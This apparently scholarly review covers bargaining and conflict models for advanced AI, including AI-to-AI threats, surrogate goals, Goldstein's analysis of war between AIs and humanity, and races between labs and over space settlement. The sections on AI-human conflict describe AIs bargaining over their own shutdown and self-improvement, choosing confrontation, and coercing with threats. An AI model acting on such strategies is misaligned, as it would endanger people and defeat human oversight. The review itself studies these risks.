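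An AI might insist on its rule because giving in would invite exploitation. It might also have learned to insist from human examples or from the other AIs in its training, which Torges compares to human upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Two AIs from separate developers could likewise have different expectations, including about when a threat is a bluff.

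Leaving the problem to the AIs may not solve it. Any common rule they choose would favour one of them, so agreeing on a rule is another bargaining problem. They might reason their way to a rule that both accept, but nothing guarantees that developers will train them to do so. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) lists ways that even an AI that tries to do what its developers want could get into a conflict they would oppose, for example by misunderstanding what they want from cooperation.

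The ability to make binding commitments can cause a commitment race, in which each side tries to lock in its demand before the other does. For two equal rivals with φ = 0.8, if neither commits, they split the prize 50–50. If only one commits to demanding 55, the other does best to accept 45. If both commit, neither can back down, so they fight and each expects 40. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time and lose 5% of the prize on average. If they can instead commit to demanding 58, each commits 80% of the time, they fight 64% of the time, and the average loss is 13%.

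This waste disappears if each side can see the other's commitment before making its own, or can make its demand depend on what the other has promised. But a side that expects to yield to an earlier commitment has a reason to commit before checking whether the other has committed.

Torges thinks today's developers could deal with these problems better than their AIs, because the developers don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour them and so have less to argue about. They could agree on common training methods or test their systems against each other before release. Torges warns that a rule requiring new systems to fit in with existing ones could encourage developers to rush, since the first to release a system would set the terms.

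### Threats

Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation. For example, an AI power might demand 30 units from another and threaten to do 100 units of damage if refused, even though carrying out the threat would lose it 5 units. A victim that knows this can normally refuse, because the threatener would gain nothing by doing the damage after a refusal. But if the threatener can bind itself in advance to do the damage, the victim does better to hand over the 30 units.

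Some victims refuse to give in because they don't believe the threat. Others have committed to never giving in, hoping to deter threats. This works only if threateners learn of the policy before making a threat and expect most victims to follow it.

With these figures, threats are profitable if more than one victim in seven pays. If 15% pay, the threatener gains an average of a quarter of a unit per threat, while its victims suffer an average of 85 units of damage.

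Conflict can also harm people outside the dispute. If the victim of a threat is an AI that cares about human welfare, the threat may be to harm people. An attack on a power grid would also harm customers in neutral countries. The bargaining range includes only what the two sides would lose, so harm to outsiders gives a side an extra reason to settle only if that side cares about them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed giving AIs "surrogate goals" to limit this damage. Designers would give an AI an additional aim, such as preventing some otherwise harmless event, and make it respond to threats against that aim as it would to threats against its real ones. A threatener could still demand resources, but carrying out the threat would destroy little of real value. The idea works only if threateners believe the AI truly cares about the surrogate.

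### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein applies the theory of bargaining and war to AIs that have roughly as much power as humanity and conflicting goals. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones wouldn't need to bargain. The AIs wouldn't need a government to go to war, since loosely organised groups could fight as guerrillas.

People and AIs would find it hard to judge each other's strength, because nobody has fought such a war and some weapons, such as a virus that kills people but can't harm software, would work on only one side. People might also assume that AIs will always obey, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. With φ = 0.8, they would then demand at least 80% of what was at stake. The AIs would accept the remaining 20% only if they put their own chance of winning at 25% or less.

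People may want to keep the ability to switch AIs off, and AIs may want to improve themselves. Both are likely subjects of negotiation, and whichever side gives way would have less power in the next round of talks. Goldstein adds that AI abilities can jump suddenly, which leaves little time for the gradual concessions that can keep a declining power from attacking.

A war between people and AIs might also be harder to limit. Human enemies often rely on focal points, which are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. Examples include a river or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. But AIs may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs, and data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

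In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So holding back makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Without familiar limits on war, the sides may not be that confident.

Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, caps on their growth and a clear separation between civilian and military AIs. People could give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. They could also publish a list that paired each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if AIs destroyed that city, an idea adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard. Some of the proposals are in tension with each other. AIs that reasoned like people would be easier to bargain with, but Goldstein also suggests building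 AIs that think very differently from one another, so that they would struggle to unite against humanity.

In Goldstein's model, even AIs with hostile goals prefer a deal to conflict if both sides agree on the odds of winning and can trust each other to keep the deal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that a sufficiently capable AGI with a long enough time horizon will choose confrontation by default unless strong alignment or institutions restrain it.

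Two AI powers would probably find it easier to limit a war with each other than people and AIs would, because both would have data centres to protect and each could retaliate in kind. But sudden shifts in power would be just as dangerous between two AI powers as between people and AIs.

### One AI with several owners

Rivals could avoid bargaining between their AIs by building one AI together. They would still have to agree on what it should do, which is harder if they expect different things to happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out the form of an efficient agreement, meaning one where no other policy would improve one owner's expected outcome without worsening another's.

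In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, even though neither cares about the colour.

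Critch and Russell prove that an efficient AI gives each owner's interests a priority of

starting weight × probability the owner gave to what the AI has since observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's when the cake turns out to be red. No policy with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value of 27. The weights stay fixed only if the owners always make the same predictions.

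Small differences in predictions add up. If Alice gave each of ten independent events a 60% chance, Bob gave each a 40% chance, and all ten happened, Alice's share of the total weight would rise from half to 98%, and the AI would serve her almost exclusively.

Together the owners expect 54 from the bet, but whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Halving the cake would have given them 40 in total. So an agreement can be efficient by the owners' beliefs and still lose a quarter of the value they could have had. The loser also has a reason to break the agreement once the colour is known. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach depends on owners who keep to the contract after the AI has settled their bets.

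They still see shared AI as a way to avoid an arms race. If two nations can't agree on a policy for a joint system, they may build separate ones and have less time to make either safe. Torges also tends to favour a joint system, partly because its owners would find it harder to back out. But separate systems with compatible bargaining rules would probably be easier to manage. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem, although countries have shared the costs of projects like the International Space Station.

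### Whether agreements could stop competition

Competition can reduce value even if nobody fights. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Similarly, competition among digital minds might favour those that work hardest and gradually eliminate their other traits, perhaps even consciousness.

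Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that each power could ignore its competitors. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that none of them will exist. For example, if there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence is then too weak, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular figures, but argues that nobody can dismiss the possibility without being very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

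Groups can sometimes coordinate without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They checked on one another, so no outside power had to enforce the rules. Greater wealth might also make coordination easier, because people who already have a lot gain less from taking more. But AIs might not share this trait, and one that always wanted more resources would be as willing to fight over them when it was rich as when it was poor.

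If AI powers could make binding agreements, they might be able to end this kind of competition permanently. The terms would depend on who held power at the time of signing. If each AI were loyal to a political leader rather than to the country, a few leaders could divide the world among themselves and leave everyone else with nothing. Assadi also warns that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. Little value would be lost to conflict under either outcome, but most people might still be worse off than under an armed peace.

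## Races to build AI, their spending and their neglected safety

AI developers already compete without binding agreements to restrain them. In the contests described so far, each rival spent its own resources to raise its chance of winning. An AI developer can also raise its chance by skipping precautions, which creates a risk that its rivals and everyone else share.

### Early models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model N teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

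Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/N. The two effects balance when s = µ/(eN), so

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(eN)

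The risk is zero if µ is at least eN, where e is the enmity between teams and N is the number of teams. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, so their risk is zero, and the risk for five teams falls to 60%. Setting e = 1 is an extreme assumption, since it means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

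Armstrong and colleagues also find that giving teams more information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who can see that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

In this model the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In that case, information about rivals can reduce the danger as well as increase it, because teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete.

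Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, study who would enter a race in which every team pays for research but only the winner gains. They find that only the most competitive teams take part, and they expect few teams because AGI is hard to build. Races with two, three or five teams therefore matter more than races with a hundred.

### A small advantage for one and a risk for all

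In 1942, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A later hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

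In Polborn's own model, N players each choose how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger, but if anyone crosses an unknown limit, all the players suffer a catastrophe. If nobody does, Tullock's formula determines who wins the prize, with looseness in place of spending.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 10, each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and m is 3. The risk of catastrophe is proportional to how loose the looser lab's restrictions are, and it starts at 1% for both labs. If one lab loosens its restrictions by 5%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 54%. This raises its expected value by almost 0.4, while the increase in risk to 1.05% lowers it by only about 0.05. Its rival now faces the extra risk with a smaller chance of winning, so it loosens its restrictions to match. The odds are then even again, but the risk stays at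 1.05%, so each lab expects 3.90 instead of 3.95.

The same temptation remains at the new level. If C is what a catastrophe costs each player, the labs stop loosening when the risk p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = mV(N − 1) ÷ [N(NC + V)]

In the example, p is 6.7%. Each lab then loses 2 units on average, so both would be better off if one had given the prize to the other and neither had taken any risk. The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race.

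The risk rises from 2.3% when decisiveness (m) is 1 to 42% when m is 30. If m is high enough, all players drop every restriction, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

Polborn also shows that the most reckless player sets the level of risk for everyone. If one lab values the prize at 100 and the other still values it at 10, the risk rises from 6.7% to 33%. The cautious lab has no reason to stay stricter than its rival, since it would lose strength without making anyone safer.

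### Firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

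In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Firms still race when there are more competitors than that, even though the winner can also expect to lose.

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom, in which case every firm loses 100. Otherwise, the firm that builds it gains 100 and the others gain nothing. The winner expects 40 − 60 = −20, but a firm that lets a rival win expects −60. In a race between four equal firms, each expects 0.4 × 25 − 60 = −50. A firm that quits expects −60 because the other three could still cause doom, so all four keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the model's three authors work, says this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

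Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model, but it makes AGI safer only when the number of firms is below the critical level. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that subsidising a developer typically reduces the danger if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often increases the danger if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

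### An attempt to put numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. Hirshleifer's logistic rule, applied to arrival dates, allocates the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

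A lab that delays by one month loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win. Since it controls only a third of the total hazard, it will accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut the total hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Labs that decided together would accept any one-month delay that cut the hazard by more than 0.25 points, because a joint delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning.

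Gan takes two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the labs coordinated, they would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If they kept racing but the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early, they would slow down and the risk would be 49%.

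These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan chose the sensitivity to a lead so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The 75% is the forecasters' judgement, and if it is replaced with 25%, coordination cuts the risk to 4%.

In both Gan's analysis and the Chicago model, one lab's restraint would lead others to slow down, but Gan finds the effect limited. If one of the three labs nearly stops its research, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

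Safety work can also be partly self-defeating. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs race harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states racing to deploy risky technology, finds that such reactions can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer.

### More racers, more danger?

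The models disagree about the effect of extra competitors:

| Number of racers (N) | Armstrong and colleagues (µ = 1, e = 1) | Polborn (V = 10, C = 100, m = 3) | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6.7% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 6.1% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 5.3% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 4.7% | 81% |

The size of the results depends on the chosen inputs, but their direction follows from how each model represents risk. In Armstrong's model, a team's recklessness matters only if the team wins, which becomes less likely as it faces more rivals. In Gan's model, each lab contributes a smaller share of the total hazard as the number of labs grows, so it gives less weight to the harm it causes.

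In Polborn's model, a player that crosses the limit destroys itself regardless of how many rivals it has, so adding rivals does little to reduce the harm it risks. But it has less to gain, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Two competitors are therefore the worst case, as long as each player values winning less than avoiding catastrophe.

Polborn's formula exaggerates this effect because it only rules out small changes in behaviour. For ten players with m = 3, it gives a risk of 2.6%. But at that level, a player would gain by becoming twice as loose as everyone else, which would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47%. The safest level at which no player would gain from such a jump is about 3.4%, which is still lower than the 6.7% for two players.

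The result also depends on all the players facing the same unknown limit, so that ten cautious labs are no more dangerous than one. This assumption fits a flaw shared by every AI of a certain power, but not separate accidents at different labs. If two labs each ran their own 6.7% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 13%. With ten labs each running a 3.4% risk, it would be 29%. AI could bring both kinds of danger, so Polborn's result is a weak reason to welcome more competitors.

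### Whether racers would stop

In the models so far, each developer chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed as they watch each other. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI advances beyond what safety research can handle. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. If the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

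Firms may accept a hazard that is high for everyone else. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research, and the firms discount future profits by 12% a year. If racing adds a 4% annual hazard of disaster, it is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.10 + 0.04) = 16.7 times current annual profits, and keeping pace is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.05) = 14.3 times. Both firms prefer to race and lose nothing by their own values, although the chance of disaster within 20 years is 55%.

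In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they race only a limited distance past the point where a monopolist would stop. If they learn of it slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain, since neither gains by stopping when its rival won't notice and follow.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A greater risk of catastrophe makes this region larger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's first model a high enough risk rules out racing. One likely reason is that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down and expect its rival to respond. Danger deters a firm much less if it expects its rival to go ahead regardless.

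### Governments and the Manhattan Trap

For governments, the prize would be security more than profit. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for a crash American programme to build superintelligence before China does rests on two assumptions that make racing self-defeating. The assumptions, which they grant, are that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put survival first.

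A rival that understood what was coming would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the project finished. This is the commitment problem that can lead a declining power to attack. A state that survived this period might still lose control of its AI, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner. The AI would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose very fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Whoever controlled the AI might also gain enough power at home to end democracy.

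Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever it expected the other to do.

Which of the two applies depends on how likely a state is to get past all three dangers. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 100 to each state, and being the only state with a controlled superintelligence is worth 150. If a state has an 80% chance of getting past each danger, it gets past all three 51% of the time. Racing alone is then worth 77, so the state does better to hold back if its rival does too. If each chance is 90%, racing alone is worth 109, and the state would break an agreement even if it expected its rival to keep it.

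Even with the 80% chances, a state needs fairly high trust in its rival to hold back. If both states race and each is equally likely to finish first, racing is worth 38 to each. If a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 62% likely to do the same.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. When the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk exceeds the gain, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. So two governments could agree on how the race works and still choose differently because they disagree about the danger.

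### Do these models show that most value would be lost?

It is sometimes said that most models of AI races show rivals competing away most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases. A fair test is to compare racing with coordination in each model, treating a catastrophe as the loss of everything:

| Model | Expected value lost in a mild case | In a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 0% (two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5) | 80% (five teams, µ = 1, e = 1) |
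| Polborn, two players | 2% (m = 1) | 42% (m = 30) |
| Gan, three labs | 22% (full-speed risk of 25%) | 73% (full-speed risk of 75%) |

Gan's severe case, for example, compares a 25% chance of survival with a 94% chance under coordination.

The claim is right about the worst cases, but almost any model of a shared danger has a case in which nearly everything is lost. The same equations also produce mild cases. The outcome depends mainly on decisiveness, enmity and the danger of the technology itself, and nobody has measured any of these for AI. So the models support the weaker claim that competition makes developers less careful than they would be if they cooperated, but they don't establish how much value would be lost.

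These models also tend to treat safety purely as something that slows a developer down. But customers don't want products that fail, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage firms to prevent many kinds of accident. It finds that competition doesn't encourage them to prevent rare catastrophes, because doing so gives a firm no reliable advantage over its competitors. During a race, firms may therefore make their everyday products more reliable while neglecting the catastrophes that matter most in these models.

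### How much of the spending is waste

The formulas for dissipation treat all of a contestant's spending as lost, so applying them directly to AI budgets would overstate the waste. Buying missiles to take an asteroid makes nobody richer, but a data centre built to win an AI race can also run a hospital's software. Even a lab that loses the race may leave behind better chips, trained engineers and published results.

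A better estimate starts from what the developers would have spent if they had worked together:

waste = total spending − what a joint project would have spent − extra payments that only enrich suppliers − lasting value of the extra equipment and knowledge

Suppose three labs spend 100 each, 300 in total, and a joint project would have got the same result for 150. The race then accounts for the extra 150. Of that, 30 went on higher prices for scarce chips and higher pay for scarce researchers, which moved money from the labs to other people and didn't destroy it. Another 80 bought data centres that are worth only 40 to customers once the race is over. The remaining 40 paid for research that repeated what other labs had found. Subtracting the 30 transferred and the data centres' lasting value of 40 leaves a waste of 150 − 30 − 40 = 80, or 27% of total spending.

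The estimate depends on how long the equipment stays useful. If the extra chips were obsolete by the end of the race, the waste would rise to 120. On the other hand, firms often do too little research because others get much of the benefit without paying for it. If the extra research led to discoveries that a joint project would have missed, the waste could fall to zero or below. But research that makes AI more dangerous before anyone can control it may do more harm than good.

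Abraham and colleagues cite 2023 estimates that put annual private investment in AI at about $200 billion and AI's potential value at $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year. Investment would then be about 1% of the value, whereas three equal rivals in Tullock's contest with m = 1 would together spend 67% of the prize. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because developers compete only for the value they can keep, and most of it would go to users. If developers could keep 3% of $17 trillion, the same investment would be 39% of their prize.

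Borrowing changes who bears the loss but not how much is wasted. If a developer borrows 100 to build a data centre, goes bankrupt, and the building sells for 40, its lenders lose up to 60. The new owner can still run the data centre, but society loses resources if it stands idle, if it should never have been built, or if the bankruptcy disrupts other businesses. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the probability of a crash in the industry at 25%. Investors could lose a great deal in such a crash even if most of the equipment stayed in use.

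Racing also takes computing power away from today's users. In Gan's model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and leave 45% for customers, while coordinating labs put in less than 0.1% and leave almost 95%. But customers of coordinating labs would wait years longer for better AI, so apart from the lower risk of catastrophe, it isn't clear that they would be better off.

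If the prize is large enough, wasted spending matters much less than added danger. Suppose the three labs that waste 80 units are competing over a future worth 10,000. The waste is 0.8% of that value. If their haste raised the chance of losing the whole future by one percentage point, the expected loss would be larger, at 100 units.

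## Races to settle space and how much they could use up

In an AI race, wasted spending is small compared with the value of a long future because the racers own so little at the start. A race to settle space could be different because each star a power wins gives it more resources to spend on the race for the next one, so spending can grow along with the prize.

### Life at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle space, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Colonists send out "seeds", spacecraft that can start a colony at another star and later launch more seeds from it. The first seed to land at an empty star keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim against spacecraft that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists differ in what they want, and each colony decides for itself when to launch its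 seeds, how far to send them and how fast.

After many generations, the only colonists left at the frontier are those whose ancestors did whatever it took to stay there. To stay there, each colony must have at least one successor, where

successors per colony = seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive the trip

Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives the flight to the next star. Each colony then has 100 successors, far more than the one it needs to replace itself. Some colonists will instead fly three times as far without stopping. If the danger is the same in every light-year, only one in 1,000 of their seeds survives, which is just enough. But they save the time they would have spent growing at two stars along the way, so they become the new frontier. Hanson shows that at a stable frontier, on average, only one of the seeds launched from a star survives to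 settle another.

Frontier colonists therefore put everything they can into expansion. They would trade a trillion ordinary seeds for a million that face half the danger per light-year. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Hanson's model is a reason to expect waste, but he doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the colonists would use up. They may leave most of them untouched. Colonists in a hurry might ignore starlight and the mass of the stars, because large engineering projects would take too long to be worthwhile. Slower settlers could use these later, but those travelling at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume of space that the first wave did.

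The fraction lost could be tiny. If settlers took a little over 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and spent all the light from every star on the race during that time, they would use roughly a hundred-thousandth of the light of a star like the Sun, which shines for about ten billion years. One researcher who used to think an uncoordinated race would probably waste most of the galaxy's resources now puts the chance at about 30%, partly because Hanson never estimated the loss.

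The loss could be much larger if settlers could turn matter directly into energy, since they could then burn a whole star quickly. Whether they would want to depends on how much this would help them win.

### A contest for a second galaxy

Suppose two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they own. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of everything burned, as in Tullock's contest with m = 1. If R is what each owns at the start and V is the value of the prize, the first power ends up with

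R − x₁ + V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂)

Here R is 0.5 and V is 1, so each power burns V/4, a quarter of a galaxy. Together they burn half of the first galaxy, which is a quarter of the two galaxies combined. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had split the second galaxy peacefully.

With a larger prize, they burn more, but only until they run out. The share of the total that they lose is

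(V/2) ÷ (1 + V) if V is 2 or less, and 1 ÷ (1 + V) if V is more than 2

| Value of the prize, in galaxies (V) | Amount burned | Share of the total lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% |

The loss peaks at a third of the total when V is 2. More rivals or a higher m can raise the peak, but the loss in a single round of this contest can never exceed half. The rivals can't use up more than the first galaxy, and on average they won't use up more than the second is worth, since each could stay out and keep what it has.

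This simple contest leaves open whether burning more really does win more territory, and what happens when the winners race again.

### What extra speed buys

In a race for empty stars, the obvious use for extra energy is to go faster. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out how much speed a very advanced civilisation could buy. Suppose it builds probes from a fraction f of its resources and turns the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The probes then reach

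speed = speed of light × √(1 − f²)

| Share of resources in the probes (f) | Energy per probe, relative to the energy in its own mass | Speed, relative to light | Years to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 86.6% | 115,470 |
| 10% | 9 | 99.5% | 100,504 |
| 1% | 99 | 99.995% | 100,005 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.99995% | 100,000 |

Increasing the energy per probe ninefold saves about 15,000 years. A further elevenfold increase saves another 500 years, and a tenfold increase after that saves five more.

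These diminishing returns alone don't end the race. If the first probe to arrive takes the star, a five-year lead is as good as a 15,000-year lead. But if accidents and repairs on the way change arrival times by decades, a five-year lead hardly affects who wins. In contest models, decisiveness (m) then falls as both sides approach the speed of light, and so does the reason to spend more on speed.

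The thin gas between the stars also limits how fast probes can travel. At 94% of the speed of light, it would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, and a long thin rod at about 99.995%. Dust grains are also dangerous, although heavier probes can survive larger grains.

A probe that has to stop at its destination must also carry fuel for braking. Even with a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light, a probe travelling at 99.5% of light speed would need a starting mass 20 times that of its payload. With a fusion rocket, the ratio would be about 64,000 at only 86.6% of light speed.

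Speed alone would use up very little of the universe. By Sandberg's figures, one solar system's worth of mass and energy could send more than five million kilograms of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. Even if settlers went much faster, putting a hundred million times as much energy into each probe as its own mass contains, they would need at most about a hundred million solar systems, out of roughly 10²² stars.

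### Probes as lottery tickets

Once both sides' probes travel as fast as they can, a side can still improve its odds by sending more of them. Sandberg acknowledges that this could in principle use up any amount of resources, since each extra probe is another chance to win.

Tullock's contest fits this race almost exactly. If all probes are equally fast and luck decides which arrives first, each side's chance of winning a star is its share of the probes sent there, as in Tullock's contest with m = 1. Two equal rivals would then together use up resources worth half the star's value. So even if a race for speed used few resources, it could turn into a race to send more probes that used up far more.

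Rivals can use up only what they already own, which at the start is a tiny fraction of what they are racing for. Two powers that share one solar system and race for ten billion stars can use up only that solar system, a ten-billionth of the total. If they then own the whole galaxy and race directly for the rest of the reachable universe, they can use up resources equal to only about a trillionth of it. The loss can be large only if they settle space in many smaller steps.

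### Short hops and long ones

In a hypothetical case, a settled region grows as a sphere, and resources are spread evenly through space. Two equal rivals compete for each new shell of territory the same way they competed for the second galaxy, using whatever they have left from earlier rounds.

If each hop extends the sphere's radius by 10%, its volume grows by a third. The rivals already own more than enough to burn half the value of each new shell in the race for it, and after many hops they have lost half of everything they ever reached. If each hop doubles the radius, the new shell holds seven times as much as everything inside it. The rivals then burn all they own to win it, which is only an eighth of the new total.

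| Growth in radius per hop | Growth in volume per hop | Share eventually lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 50% |
| 26% | 2 times | 50% |
| 50% | 3.4 times | 30% |
| 100% | 8 times | 13% |
| 900% | 1,000 times | 0.1% |

If the volume at most doubles with each hop, the loss is a half. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by the factor by which the volume grows. With a high enough m, rivals who made short hops would lose nearly everything, because they would use up the full value of each shell. But long hops would keep the loss small at any m, because the rivals can never use up more than they already own.

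Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Sandberg comes from how many generations they expect settlement to take. Hanson's colonists settle space over so many generations that selection determines how they behave. Sandberg builds on his work with Stuart Armstrong, which found that a civilisation could send probes to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. That plan involves few generations, so competition has fewer chances to use up resources or change what settlers want.

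The length of a hop depends partly on how dangerous the journey is. If the danger is constant, a probe travels some typical distance before something destroys it. The risk hardly matters for hops shorter than that, but a side that aims ten times as far must send about 22,000 probes for one to arrive, and a side that aims fifty times as far must send about 5 × 10²¹. Settlers can therefore make long hops if probes usually survive a trip between galaxies, but otherwise must stop more often.

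Settlers have another reason to stop, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach 86% farther if it stops every billion years to speed up again. Stopping more often would help little, since even continuous acceleration would add only a few more percentage points.

Rivals may also want to gather more resources before making a long journey. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of the solar system's resources, sets out immediately and arrives after 240 years. The second has only enough resources for a slower launch and would arrive after 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It must spend at least 7 years gathering resources,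 and no more than 40. The first group could have kept its lead by doing the same. Early in a race, short trips could therefore be the winning strategy even for settlers who can make long ones.

### When one side starts ahead

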